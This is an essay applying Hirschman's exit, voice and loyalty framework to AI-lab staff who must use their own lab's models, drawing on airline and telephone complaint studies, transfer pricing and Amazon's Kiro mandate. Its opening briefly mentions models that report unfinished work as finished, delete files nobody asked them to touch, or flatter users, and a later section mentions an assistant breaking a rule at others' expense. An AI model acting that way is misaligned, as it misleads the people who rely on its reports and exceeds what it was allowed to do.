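# Exit versus voice for employees using their own lab's AI models

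## Exit, voice and loyalty, and why lab staff are captive users

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also employ some of those models' heaviest users. Engineers write code with an in-house coding assistant, and researchers hand experiments to a model their colleagues trained. Sometimes the model flatters the person using it, reports unfinished work as finished, or deletes files that nobody told it to touch. Employees who encounter these faults can usually complain to the people who could fix them, but most can't easily switch to a competitor's model. A paying customer can cancel immediately but has little chance of reaching anyone who trained the model. Do complaints from staff do more to correct the model than lost subscriptions?

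A common argument about AI safety holds that companies must build well-behaved AI if they want to sell it, because people will not keep paying for an assistant that lies to them or ignores their instructions. On this view, the market will do much of what regulators would otherwise have to do. This relies on dissatisfied customers leaving. They have to notice the misbehaviour, mind it and have an alternative, and the developer has to work out from their departure what went wrong. Staff who use their own lab's model mostly have no alternative, so any correction that comes from them has to come by another route.

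The argument concerns model behaviour, meaning how a model acts towards users and others, including whether it is honest, whether it flatters, and whether it stays within its instructions. Capability is separate, because a model can get better at writing software while getting worse at reporting that the software does not run.

### How exit and voice work

The economist Albert Hirschman described both routes in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), whose vocabulary has since spread to the study of migration, political parties, trade unions and marriage. Unlike most economists of his day, he assumed that even a well-run firm in a competitive market will sometimes let its quality decline, through inattention or bad luck. Managers could often fix the problem if they knew about it and had a reason to act, and Hirschman wanted to know how they get that knowledge and that reason.

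Exit means responding to such a decline by ceasing to use or buy the product. When quality slips, some customers notice and buy elsewhere, and revenue falls. Managers see the fall, look for the cause and, if they find it in time, repair it. Customers don't have to tell managers anything for this to happen. Managers see churn, the share of paying customers who leave in a given period, but not the reasons for it, because customers who have gone to a competitor have no interest in explaining why.

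Exit leads a firm to repair a decline in quality only if some customers leave and others stay. If every customer left at the first lapse, the firm would go under before its managers had time to act, while if none left, revenue would hold steady and nobody would look for a fault. Hirschman concluded that a firm does best with a mixture of alert and inert customers. The alert ones warn the firm by leaving, and the inert ones keep paying, which gives it the time and money to fix the problem.

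Exit can also fail when customers leave in large numbers. If every firm in a market lets quality slip in the same way, each loses some dissatisfied customers but gains others from its rivals, so revenue holds steady and no manager is alarmed. If competing chatbots all flattered their users, for example, subscribers might switch between them for years without any developer losing money.

Voice means trying to get a fault fixed by complaining to people who could fix it. Hirschman wrote that it ranges "all the way from faint grumbling to violent protest". It works partly by giving them information, since a complaint can include what happened, when, and what the customer expected instead. It also works by being a nuisance, because somebody has to read the complaint, answer it, and perhaps explain to a superior or a journalist why nothing has changed. At some point, fixing the fault becomes less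 trouble than dealing with the complaints.

Voice takes time and effort, and its result is uncertain, whereas a customer who leaves for a better product gets the better product. People therefore tend to complain only when they think somebody might listen. Too much voice can also be a problem, because managers who spend their days placating angry customers have less time to fix what is wrong.

Hirschman thought economists undervalued voice. His favourite example was Milton Friedman's case for school vouchers, in which Friedman wrote that parents could express their views about schools directly by withdrawing their children, and would otherwise have to go through "cumbrous" political channels. Hirschman found it odd to call withdrawal the direct way to express a view, since it is more direct to say what you think.

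### The Nigerian railways and the lazy monopoly

The book grew out of a puzzle Hirschman encountered in Nigeria in the 1960s. The state-owned railway went on performing badly for years despite lively competition from trucks. By the usual reasoning, that competition should have forced it to improve. Truckers had even taken over much of the trade in peanuts, which should have suited a railway very well because they were bulky and grew in the north, some 800 miles from the ports.

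Hirschman argued that exit did not push the railway's managers to improve because the public treasury covered their deficits. He thought voice was weak too, because the shippers who cared most about lost or late freight, and who would have complained most loudly in the capital, had switched to trucks. Without trucks, these shippers would have had to keep using the railway and would have fought to improve it.

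Hirschman then explained why the customers who care most about quality are the first to leave when it declines, whereas a price rise usually first drives away those who barely wanted the product at the old price. Customers who prize quality lose the most when it falls, and many would gladly have paid more to keep it, so they switch if a better, more expensive substitute exists. His example was a state school in decline. The parents most attentive to teaching move their children to private schools, and the parents who remain either have not noticed the decline or cannot afford to act on it. The school thus loses the people who could have pointed to exactly where it had failed. In such cases, he suggested, a tight monopoly may serve quality better than a loose one, because demanding customers cannot leave and so keep complaining.

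Hirschman used the term "lazy monopoly" for a supplier that benefits when dissatisfied customers leave. A textbook monopolist fights off all competitors so that it can exploit its customers more. A lazy one would rather be left alone, and a little competition helps by drawing away its most troublesome customers, so managers can go on serving the rest badly. Hirschman saw the same pattern in politics, where Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile because they could do less harm there.

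The theory predicts, against common sense, that an AI lab that lets its most demanding engineers use a rival's model may please them but lose the complaints it would have learned most from. A lab that refuses keeps getting those complaints, but it also gets some angry engineers and slower work. Whether refusing leads to a better model depends on what managers do with the complaints. If they ignore them, the lab is simply a bad supplier with a monopoly. Studies of airlines and telephone companies have measured whether captive customers do complain more.

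### Loyalty and the threat to leave

Loyalty, in this scheme, is an attachment that makes a user stay, and perhaps complain, when leaving would otherwise be the better choice. Hirschman valued it because it delays exit. A loyal customer who notices a decline stays for a while, hoping that someone will act and willing to act personally. Loyalty is most useful when a close substitute is available and only sentiment keeps customers from switching, which is also when it looks least rational. Without that sentiment, the firm's alert customers would all leave at the first lapse, before voice could have any effect.

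Critics have pointed out that loyalty can just as well produce silence. This risk is greater for employees than for customers. A shop's most loyal customers may be the ones who ask for the manager, but an employee who complains may look disloyal to the person who decides on promotions, so a loyal employee has a reason to keep quiet. Complaints can also lose their effect when they become routine. Hirschman used the American debate on the Vietnam War to describe the official dissenter, whose objections everyone expects and therefore discounts. President Johnson is said to have greeted one such adviser as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". An engineer who has objected to flattery in the last five versions of a model may well be in the same position, though an outsider probably couldn't tell.

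Complaints carry weight because the complainer might leave. Making it easier to leave gives each complaint more weight but also means fewer complaints. Exit should therefore be possible, but not so easy or attractive that people leave before trying anything else.

Hirschman first argued that people use voice less as exit becomes easier. In a 1993 article, he revised this view in light of what happened in East Germany in 1989. The mass departure of citizens emboldened those who wished to stay to demand change in the streets, and exit and voice reinforced each other.

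### A criticism from game theory

If complaints get their force from the threat to leave, complaints from people who cannot leave should have no force. In *Power and Politics*, William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder (2013) modeled this idea as a simple game between a citizen and a government. The game applies equally well to a user and a developer.

Suppose a fault has deprived the user of a benefit worth 1, and the developer gains 1 by not fixing it. E is what the user would get by leaving, c is the burden of complaining, and L is what the user's staying is worth to the developer. The user can leave, put up with the fault, or complain. After a complaint, the developer either fixes the fault or ignores the user, who may then leave or stay.

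The solution comes from working backwards from the developer's response to a complaint. If the user has a good alternative, so that E is above 0, the user leaves when ignored and the developer is left with 1. If the developer repairs the fault, it gives up the 1 and keeps L. It will therefore repair the fault whenever L is greater than 1, meaning that it needs the user more than it needs the gain. If E is below 0, the user stays even when ignored, so the developer gets 1 + L by ignoring the complaint and only L by repairing the fault. It does better to ignore the complaint however large L is, and the user, who can foresee this, does not complain. Even a user with a good alternative will complain only if 1 − c, the value of a successful complaint, is more than E.

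On these assumptions, a lab could depend entirely on its engineers and still have no reason to listen to them about a tool they cannot stop using.

Hirschman argued that people with nowhere else to go are not powerless, because they have the strongest motive to make trouble. His example was the Republican Party in 1964, when activists who would never have voted for a Democrat secured Barry Goldwater's nomination. The standard theory of elections predicted that the party would move to the centre and take those activists for granted. To include this kind of pressure in the game, let b stand for the developer's gain from leaving the fault alone, in place of the fixed 1, and let n be the nuisance it suffers from complaints that it ignores. A developer whose users cannot leave now gets b + L − n from leaving the fault alone and L from repairing it, so it repairs the fault whenever n is greater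 than b.

Many faults in a model bring the developer no benefit, so b is zero or less, and they persist only because nobody in charge has noticed them. Clark, Golder and Golder's game leaves out such faults because both players know everything from the start, so a complaint can't tell the developer anything new. When a complaint does contain new information, it is as useful from someone who will never leave as from anyone else. The criticism does hold for faults that benefit the developer. If flattery keeps subscribers coming back, for example, b is large, and captive staff would have to make themselves a very great nuisance before their complaints outweighed it.

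### How staff can leave, and how far

Economists and regulators call a buyer who cannot or will not change supplier a captive customer. The classic case is a mine at the end of a railway spur, whose owner had to pay whatever the railway charged. A captive internal customer is a unit or an employee required, or in practice obliged, to use their own firm's product. Some labs make their staff captive through an in-house mandate, a rule that staff must use the firm's own tool or get approval to use a rival's. Even without a mandate, staff have reasons not to switch. Pasting confidential, unreleased code into a competitor's product would hand it to the competitor. A rival's terms of use may forbid work on competing models. The in-house tool already connects to the firm's systems, and it is free for the engineer.

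Firms also have a legitimate reason to want staff to use their own product in daily work, a practice the software industry calls dogfooding. It is done partly to find the product's faults, and it assumes that employees who find one will report it. Dogfooding therefore relies on voice from people whose exit the firm has made difficult.

Ordinary captive customers tend to be harmed by high prices. Engineers seldom see a bill for the in-house model, because accountants handle any charges between divisions, so captivity harms them through lower quality and slower fixes. In *Service Captivity* (2020), Steven Rayburn, Marlys Mason and Maarten Volkers described the captive consumer as someone without choice, voice or power. A lab's employees lack choice but have more voice than almost any customer, because they can use internal message boards and bug trackers and sometimes sit near the people responsible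 for the model. How much power they have varies from lab to lab.

An employee can exit by switching to another model while staying in the job (tool exit) or by leaving the employer (job exit). The difference affects what an employee can credibly threaten when making a complaint. An engineer whom three other companies would hire tomorrow has excellent alternatives to the job, even if the employer blocks every rival tool. But few people resign because a coding assistant is annoying, and managers know it, so the threat of job exit is credible mainly over serious matters.

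An engineer can also go back to doing some work by hand, such as writing tests, without telling anyone. Researchers on employment added a similar response to Hirschman's scheme and called it neglect, meaning that employees put in less effort, take less care and are absent more often. Here the engineer neglects only the tool, and may be working harder than ever. The developer loses no revenue and receives no report, so unless someone is watching the usage figures, it will not know that anything is wrong.

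None of these departures is complete. Hirschman noted that people cannot fully exit from a public good, meaning something whose benefits or harms reach everyone whether or not they take part. Parents who move a child to a private school still live in a town whose other children attend the state school, so its quality still affects them. An employee who stops using a model is similarly still affected by it, and resigning changes little about this. The model reaches millions of people, some of whom will act on its advice or receive work it produced, and the employee also shares in the company's reputation.

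Hirschman concluded that someone who cares about an organisation's public effects may stay longer than seems sensible, for fear that it would get worse without them, and may feel less able to leave the worse it becomes. He also concluded that someone who does leave has reason to do so publicly, since speaking out from outside may be the only influence they have left. Leaving a job at a lab can therefore become a form of voice, which cancelling a subscription rarely does.

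### Four questions for comparing cases

Staff complaints and customer losses differ in more than strength. The four questions below separate these differences to make the cases that follow easier to compare. They do not come from Hirschman or any other published scheme.

*Exposure* is whether the person who might complain encounters the fault at all. It depends on whether staff and customers have the same version of the model, and on what they use it for. A programmer, for example, may never have the kind of long personal conversation in which flattery does harm. Exposure also depends on the number of users. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 will reach about ten people in a population of a million, but in a company of 2,000 there is only about a 2% chance that even one employee will see it.

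*Diagnostic content* is how much the developer can learn from a signal about what is wrong and why. A fall in subscriptions has very little. A message such as "it got worse this week" has somewhat more, and a report with a full record of the session may be enough for an engineer to reproduce the fault the same day.

*Pressure* is the harm or trouble a developer faces if it ignores a signal. The obvious form is lost revenue, but angry colleagues, bad publicity and the risk that valued people will resign also count. Pressure doesn't depend on diagnostic content. A perfectly clear bug report may put no pressure on the developer, and a wave of cancellations may lose it a lot of money without showing what went wrong.

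*Direction* is whether heeding a signal would make the model's behaviour better or worse. Hirschman had little need to ask this, because he wrote about declines in quality that customers could recognise. With AI models, what customers want can differ from good behaviour. A user may like flattery and cancel when the developer removes it, or may be content with an assistant that completes a task by breaking a rule at someone else's expense. The argument that the market will produce well-behaved AI holds only where heeding customers' signals would improve the model's behaviour. The same test applies to signals from staff, who have preferences and deadlines of their own.

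### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented to show how the questions work. A company sells a chatbot to 1,000,000 subscribers at $20 a month, and its 2,000 employees use the same model at work. A new version occasionally claims to have checked a fact when it has not. This fault affects 5% of users in each group.

Among subscribers, then, 50,000 people meet it. If a tenth of them leave, the company loses 5,000 subscribers and $100,000 a month. That is real pressure, although it is only 0.5% of the $20 million in monthly revenue. Managers also can't tell from the cancellations why people left. If 40,000 subscribers cancel in an ordinary month for other reasons, managers see about 45,000 cancellations and may attribute the rise to a competitor's launch, the school holidays or a price change.

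Among staff, 100 people encounter the fault, and 20 of them send in reports with logs, the stored records of what the user typed and what the model did. The company loses no revenue, and it gets 20 documented examples of the fault from people its engineers can question the same day.

| Group | People who meet the fault | Response | Revenue lost per month | Cause stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 subscribers | 50,000 | 5,000 leave | $100,000 | No |
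| 2,000 staff, same version | 100 | 20 send reports with logs | None | Yes |
| 2,000 staff, exposure set to zero | 0 | No reports | None | No |

The lost revenue gives managers a reason to look for a fault, and the reports help engineers find it. On their own, 20 reports about an occasional false claim could sit for months behind more urgent work, and the company could respond to an unexplained loss of $100,000 a month by redesigning its pricing page. These figures leave out subscribers' complaints. If one in a hundred of the 45,000 who stayed wrote in, the company would have 450 more messages, most of them probably without logs.

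Staff exposure could instead be zero, perhaps because employees run a newer version without the fault, or because the fault appears only in conversations about health, which few of them hold at work. In that case, 50,000 subscribers would still meet the fault, 5,000 would still leave, and the company would still lose $100,000 a month, but staff reports would drop from 20 to none. A better reporting form, a more loyal workforce or managers who welcomed criticism would not bring those reports back, because each raises the share of affected employees who speak up, and no employee is affected. The company would have to find the cause through customer complaints or deliberate testing. Its managers could also mistake the absence of staff reports for a sign that the model is sound, when the staff have never met the fault.

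## What captive customers do: airline passengers, phone subscribers and in-house suppliers

Hirschman left it unsettled whether captive customers complain more because they have no other recourse, or less because they can't threaten to leave. Economists have since counted complaints about American airlines and telephone companies in places where leaving was easy and where it was hard. The customers they studied were only partly captive. A passenger in a city where one airline runs most of the flights can still book a slower or less convenient trip with another. Unlike engineers using an in-house model, passengers also pay for the service.

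### Late flights and angry tweets

Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, used Twitter to measure voice because tweets are public, whereas most complaints go privately to firms that have no wish to publish them. They bought every tweet from August 2012 to July 2014 that mentioned one of the seven largest US airlines, more than 11 million. Nearly half were about something else, such as Manchester United. They dropped these, along with retweets, the airlines' own messages and a few unusual days, including those around a fake bomb threat, which left 3,860,528 tweets.

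About 36% of these tweets came from users whose profiles named a city with a major airport. The economists treated that city as the passenger's home market and counted the tweets about each airline from each city on each day. This gave them 318,077 combinations of airline, city and day across 82 cities, with an average of just over four tweets each. They compared these counts with government records of how many of the airline's flights from that city left more than 15 minutes late or were cancelled.

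Gans and colleagues measured how many more tweets an airline received when it ran later than was usual for it in that city, compared with other airlines in the same city on the same day. Simply comparing cities would have been misleading, because an airline with little competition may let its punctuality slip and then get more complaints about the worse service, whether or not its passengers are stuck with it. A snowstorm affects every airline at an airport, so the daily comparison removes most of the effect of the weather. It also removes the effect of Twitter's growth over the two years.

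Airlines also differ in size. On an average day in Atlanta, Delta had about 158 late or cancelled flights and US Airways had about two. To compare airlines, the economists measured delays and tweets in standard deviations, which show how unusual a day is for that airline in that city.

When an airline's delays were one standard deviation higher, it received 0.078 standard deviations more tweets. The effect was larger where the airline operated a larger share of a city's flights. The table, from Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman's *Online Appendix to Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, shows the effect for four bands of market share and includes a second calculation that uses logarithms of the counts.

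| Airline's share of the city's flights | Share of observations | Effect of delays on tweets, in standard deviations | Effect in the logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 48% | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| 15–30% | 35% | 0.076 | 0.065 |
| 30–50% | 12% | 0.117 | 0.086 |
| Over 50% | 5% | 0.154 | 0.123 |

In the first calculation, the response to delays was about 2.4 times as strong for airlines with more than half of the flights as for those with less than 15%. In the second, it was twice as strong. For airlines with 30–50% of the flights, the response was about 85% stronger than for those with less than 15% in the first calculation, and about 40% stronger in the second. Complaints rise with dominance under both methods, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on how one counts. The journal version, *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021), again found that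 delays increased complaints, and more so for airlines with a large share of a market.

These effects are small. If the number of tweets an airline gets from a city typically varies by about 10 from day to day, one standard deviation of extra delay would bring a small airline less than one additional tweet and a dominant airline about one and a half. One reason may be that the economists could not match tweets to flights. A passenger who lives in Atlanta may be complaining about a delay in Denver.

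The additional tweets seem to be complaints rather than idle chatter from bored passengers. Delays increased tweets mentioning lateness about twice as much as other tweets, and very negative tweets nearly four times as much as very positive ones. Some of the positive ones were probably sarcastic, since the tone-scoring software gave only a 10% chance of displeasure to a message congratulating Southwest on being late five times out of five. Delays that the airlines admitted were their own fault had a larger effect than other delays, and they were the only delays whose effect was clearly stronger where the airline was dominant.

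Part of the difference between large and small airlines may come from chance variation in small tweet counts rather than from captivity. An airline with two late flights a day in a city gets so few tweets about them that the daily count is mostly chance, which would weaken the measured link between delays and tweets even if its passengers were as ready to complain as a large airline's. Gans and colleagues point out that size and dominance are not the same, since an airline can dominate a small airport with only a few flights, while several large airlines share the traffic at Boston. But most of their observations of airlines with more than half of the flights come from large hubs.

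### Whom the airlines answered

Gans and colleagues also checked which tweets the airlines answered publicly. They excluded US Airways, whose account had closed by then. The other airlines answered 21.4% of 3,477,105 tweets, and about 35% of those that included the airline's account name.

The airlines were somewhat more likely to answer passengers who were worth more to them. The odds of a reply were about 29% higher if the tweet mentioned a frequent-flier programme. The odds were also about 27% higher for passengers from cities where the airline had 30–50% of the flights, and about 19% higher where it had more than half, than for passengers from cities where it had less than 30%. The most captive passengers therefore had a smaller advantage than the middle group. Having many followers made little difference except for the 1% of users with the most, so fear of bad publicity probably did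 not prompt most replies.

The odds of a reply evidently depended much more on the company's policy for answering complaints than on which passenger was complaining. Other things being equal, the odds of a reply from American Airlines were about 55 times the odds of one from Southwest.

To explain why airlines respond to complaints at all, the economists model complaining as part of an unwritten bargain. When quality lapses, the passenger takes the trouble to complain, the airline offers some concession, and the passenger stays. If the airline offers nothing, the passenger leaves for good. The airline keeps its side of the bargain only if the passenger's future business is worth more than the concession.

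Let m be the airline's profit on each flight before any concession, s the chance of a lapse on a given flight, and δ the present value of a dollar earned on the passenger's next flight. The largest concession the airline will make is δm / (1 − δ(1 − s)), and the passenger complains only if complaining costs less than this amount.

With δ at 0.9 and a lapse on one flight in ten, the formula puts the most an airline would concede at about 4.7 times m. An airline that earns $20 a flight from a passenger would concede up to about $95, while one that earns $2 would concede up to about $9.50. If complaining takes $15 worth of trouble, passengers complain to the first airline but leave the second without complaining. Airlines that dominate an airport charge higher fares, so they lose more when a passenger goes elsewhere. On this account, their passengers complain more because they expect an answer.

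The bargain can break down, as in Clark, Golder and Golder's game, if the customer has no alternative at all and comes "crawling back", as Gans and colleagues put it, after an unanswered complaint. Complaints therefore may not keep increasing as customers' choices shrink to none. A lab that forbids rival tools is closer to a monopoly than Delta is in Atlanta.

The study doesn't show that complaints made flights more punctual. The economists could not see private replies, later improvements in service, or whether disappointed passengers switched airlines. A discussant of the research asked whether voice helps to discipline firms at all, in slides on the US competition regulator's website (FTC, 2016). The discussant also raised the possibility that tweeting was just an alternative to contacting an airline in person or by phone. If a passenger tweets to get rebooked, the airline can offer a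 seat on the next plane without finding out why the first one was late.

Among users whose first tweet in the data came in 2012, those who got a reply had about 40% higher odds of tweeting to the same airline again in the next two years, after adjusting for differences such as how many followers they had. This fits the idea of a continuing bargain, but we would also expect it if talkative customers stayed with the airline and its flights kept running late.

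### Telephone complaints as competition grew

Beard, Macher and Mayo (2015), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied complaints to the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), about local telephone companies between 1996 and 2006, when many households were getting a choice of supplier for the first time. After allowing for customers' opinions of service quality, they found fewer complaints in more competitive markets. An earlier version, *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, showed that theory alone could not settle whether competition would raise or lower complaints. The economists read their data as strong support for Hirschman's view that switching replaces complaints.

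Subscribers did switch in these years. Mondaq (2008), citing FCC data, reported that the established local companies lost more than 37 million lines between June 2000 and June 2006. Lines at all local telephone companies, old and new, fell by 26.2 million, so most of the lost lines went to cable, mobile and internet services. These national totals don't show whether the people who left were the ones who would otherwise have complained.

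Complaints could have fallen because each dissatisfied subscriber became less inclined to write to the regulator once switching was easy. They could also have fallen because the subscribers most likely to complain had left, as the most demanding shippers left the Nigerian railway, leaving those who had never been likely to write. Either way, complaints could have fallen without an established company fixing anything. A lab that let its staff use a rival's model might also see complaints fall, and its managers could easily mistake this for an improvement in their own model.

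Unlike a tweet to an airline, a complaint to a regulator reaches someone who can make trouble for the company, so it can put pressure on the company even if the customer has nowhere else to go. Engineers, unlike airline passengers, have a similar option inside the company when their own team and the team that builds the in-house tool report to the same executive.

Both studies found more complaints where leaving was harder, but their explanations differ. If customers complain because they have no other recourse, engineers who must use their own lab's model should complain a great deal. If customers complain because the supplier wants to keep their business, those engineers have much less reason to complain, unless somebody inside the lab gains by keeping them as users. Whether anybody does depends partly on how the lab charges for the tool.

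### What one division charges another

When one division of a firm supplies another, accountants often record a charge, called a transfer price. No money leaves the firm, but the price affects how much the buying division uses and how profitable each division looks. In 1956, the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out which transfer price maximises the whole firm's profit. The supplying division should charge its marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) if the product has no outside market, and the market price if it has a competitive one.

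Suppose an in-house coding tool saves an engineer 20 minutes on a task and uses $5 of computing. If the engineer's time is worth $100 an hour, those 20 minutes are worth $33.33, and the firm gains $28.33 per use. If the division that runs the tool charged $40 per use to make its own accounts look better, engineers with a budget to watch would do the task by hand, and the firm would lose that gain. If the division charged $5, they would use the tool whenever it was worth more than it costs the firm.

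The market price matters when the division could sell the same computing to customers. If it has no spare capacity and customers would pay $10 for the computing one task uses, each task an engineer runs costs the firm a $10 sale. The division should therefore charge engineers $10 per task, so that they run only tasks worth at least that much.

Charging marginal cost encourages the right amount of use but leaves the supplier no profit. In the airline model, a supplier that earns nothing from a customer (so that m is zero) will concede nothing to keep that customer. A division that charges engineers exactly what each task costs likewise has no financial reason to keep them. A higher charge would give it a reason, but only a weak one under an in-house mandate, because the engineers can't switch suppliers and the division loses revenue only when they go back to working by hand. Its managers may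 still want to do a good job, or a superior may tell them to.

Forced internal buying also removes a test of the supplier. If engineers can buy elsewhere, a division whose tool is worse or more expensive than its rivals' will lose work to them, and executives can see this without judging the tool themselves. Under a mandate, the rival's list price is still public, but no one can learn how much time the rival's tool would save on the firm's own work unless engineers try it. Usage figures for the in-house tool also become hard to interpret. Even if 95% of engineers use it, they may do so because it is good or because they have to.

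Without that test, executives have to decide whom to believe. The tool's managers can argue that engineers always grumble about new software, and engineers who have never used the rival's tool can't easily prove them wrong. Bug reports help when the tool plainly fails, but are less useful when it works but is slower than a tool the engineers haven't been allowed to try.

### What an in-house mandate has to earn

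Now suppose a rival sells a tool that saves 30 minutes on the same task and costs $12. The firm can compare the two.

| | In-house tool | Rival's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per task | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Value of that time at $100 an hour | $33.33 | $50.00 |
| Cost to the firm | $5.00 | $12.00 |
| Net gain per task | $28.33 | $38.00 |

Forbidding the rival's tool costs the firm about $9.67 a task. The rule pays only if what the firm learns from in-house use is worth more than that, leaving aside other benefits such as keeping its code away from a competitor.

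If 2,000 engineers each do ten such tasks a day for 220 days a year, they do 4.4 million tasks, and the rule costs the firm about $42.5 million a year. If one task in 500 leads to a useful report about the tool, the firm gets 8,800 reports at about $4,800 each. Some reports might be worth that, but the firm could also spend the same money on paying people to test the tool.

Most of this cost comes from the engineers' time. The rival's tool costs $7 more per task but saves another ten minutes, worth $16.67. The two tools would be equally good value if the in-house tool saved 25.8 minutes instead of 20, or if an engineer's time were worth only $42 an hour. If the firm is short of computing and could sell what each task uses for $10, the in-house tool really costs $10 a task, and the loss rises to $14.67.

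The transfer price can make this loss look smaller or larger than it is. If the in-house tool is free to engineers, their division gains $33.33 from using it and $38 from using the rival's, a difference of $4.67. If the tool's division charges $20 a task, the difference rises to $24.67. The firm as a whole loses $9.67 either way, because the charge only moves money between its divisions.

A mandate that loses money at first may pay off later if staff reports improve the tool. Suppose the reports lead to changes that save one more minute per task each month. The loss shrinks every month, and in the seventh month the in-house tool becomes slightly better value than the rival's. By then, the mandate has cost about $12.1 million, which the firm can start to earn back. This assumes that the rival's tool does not improve. If it also gains a minute a month, the in-house tool never catches up. The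 calculation also attributes every improvement to the mandate, although some engineers would have used the in-house tool and reported its faults anyway.

A firm may not need to keep all its engineers on the in-house tool to learn from them. The first report of a fault is usually worth much more than the fiftieth, but the rule costs the same for every engineer it covers. If a random 200 of the 2,000 had to use the in-house tool and the rest used the rival's, the cost would fall to about $4.25 million a year. Those 200 would still run into a fault that affects one task in 1,000 about 440 times a year, and the firm could compare their work with the other engineers'. They would probably miss a fault that affects one task in a million, which all 2,000 engineers together would encounter about four times a year.

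The case for including everyone is therefore strongest when the firm is looking for rare faults, provided that the engineers who encounter them notice and report them. The firm could avoid a mandate by letting engineers choose, but it would then lose the reports of its most demanding engineers.

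## Amazon: engineers told to use Kiro ask for Claude Code

In July 2025 Amazon released Kiro, a coding assistant that writes software from instructions in plain English. In November, senior vice-presidents Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell told staff in a memo that Kiro was the "recommended AI-native development tool for Amazon". The company would keep supporting the outside tools its engineers already used but did not plan to add more, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*.

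DeSantis and Treadwell made it harder to switch tools, but in the same memo they asked engineers for help and invited complaints about Kiro. They wrote that engineers had "a critical role shaping these products" and that the company used their feedback to improve the products.

Amazon had already begun to restrict alternatives to Kiro. In October 2025, after an assessment of about six months, it marked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, "Do Not Use". It briefly gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same label, but removed the label after a reporter asked about it, as Reuters also found. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud computing from Amazon over seven years.

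Kiro runs largely on Anthropic's Claude models. Amazon built the harness, the software around a model (prompts, memory, tools) that turns it into a product such as a coding agent. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for its models, so an engineer who preferred it to Kiro was mostly comparing harnesses.

### The request for Claude Code

By February 2026, about 1,500 Amazon employees had endorsed the formal adoption of Claude Code in an internal forum thread. Business Insider reported this from internal messages, and Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026) summarised its account. Amazon replied that it had no explicit ban on Claude Code, only stricter requirements for production use (work on code that runs in live products). TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) explained that teams needed formal approval to use an outside tool for such work.

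The engineers said the restrictions disrupted and slowed their work. Amazon had security and compliance reasons for caution, since it has to protect its own code and its customers' data. The critics objected that Amazon had imposed a broad restriction when it could have matched its controls to particular risks.

They also pointed out that Amazon was asking some employees to sell Claude Code when they could not freely use it themselves. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, offered the tool to customers through Bedrock, a platform for running AI models from several developers. One employee wrote that customers would ask why they should trust "a tool that we did not approve for internal use".

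This was probably their best argument, because executives can judge for themselves whether a sales pitch sounds odd more easily than they can check whether a rival's tool is faster. It also made up for the engineers' weak position, since they couldn't threaten to take their own business elsewhere but could point out that AWS's customers might.

The number of endorsements is harder to weigh. It shows that the discontent went well beyond a few people, but endorsing a post takes little effort, and the endorsers were self-selected. A request for Claude Code also reveals little about what is wrong with Kiro, such as whether it is slow, loses track of long tasks or makes unwanted changes. Some engineers may have explained this in the thread, but the published extracts are mostly about access.

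### The reversal in May

In early May 2026, Jim Haughwout, the vice-president responsible for Amazon's internal software tools, told staff in a note that they could now use Claude Code and that Codex would follow the next week. Tangermann reports this in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, again drawing on Business Insider, which had obtained the note. The Technology Express' *Amazon Expands Claude Code and Codex Access to Employees* reports that the change covered all corporate employees and that Codex was due on 12 May. Both tools would run through Bedrock.

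Amazon did not concede that Kiro was worse. Haughwout wrote that the company was adding tools to help staff "invent more for customers". A spokesperson said there was "no one-size-fits-all approach" to how teams work and that teams were still "primarily using" Kiro, with 83% of engineers doing so. The decision still felt to Tangermann like an admission that Kiro could not match its competitors.

Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, interpreted the restriction as a way to improve Kiro. On that reading, Amazon accepted some lost productivity in exchange for its engineers' feedback, as in the hypothetical break-even example of the 2,000 engineers. Amazon may have lifted the rule because Kiro had become good enough to compete, or because Kiro had fallen so far behind that waiting would have lost too much productivity. Amazon's public statements are consistent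 with either explanation.

### What the usage figures measure

Amazon's usage figures are its main evidence that engineers were content with Kiro. In February, it said that roughly 70% of its software engineers had used the tool at least once in January. In May, it gave a figure of 83%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, because the second was reported without a time period or a minimum amount of use.

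The figure counts anyone who used Kiro at least once in the month. If 70 engineers in a group of 100 use it in January, the figure is 70% whether they all depend on it every day or all try it once, give up and write the rest of their code by hand. While Amazon restricted the alternatives, even daily use would be weak evidence that engineers preferred Kiro.

About 30% of Amazon's engineers did not use Kiro at all in January, two months after the memo, and they are more informative than the engineers who did. Some were presumably on leave or had no code to write, and others may have been using an outside tool that Amazon still supported. But some may have tried Kiro earlier and decided against it.

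Some employees also had reasons to use AI whether or not it helped them. Amazon had set a target of more than 80% for staff use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Employees had built a leaderboard called KiroRank that scored them on their activity in Kiro, and some ran AI agents on pointless tasks to climb it. Employees told 404 Media they had cheated, one of them after managers had complained that they weren't using AI enough. Treadwell, who had signed the November memo, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

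Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May. It told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was only a trial version used by some employees, and that Amazon discourages managers from judging productivity by tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Running pointless tasks would not directly raise the 83% figure, because each engineer counts once however much their agents do, but an engineer who opens Kiro to satisfy a manager still counts.

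Terkowitz (2026) later criticised such measures in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to software engineers that Amazon published in October 2026. He called token use and adoption rates "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, but added that they correlate well with the results the company wants. That may be because AI tools make teams more productive, or partly because the most productive teams adopted them first. Either way, the correlation concerns AI tools in general and can't show whether engineers would choose Kiro.

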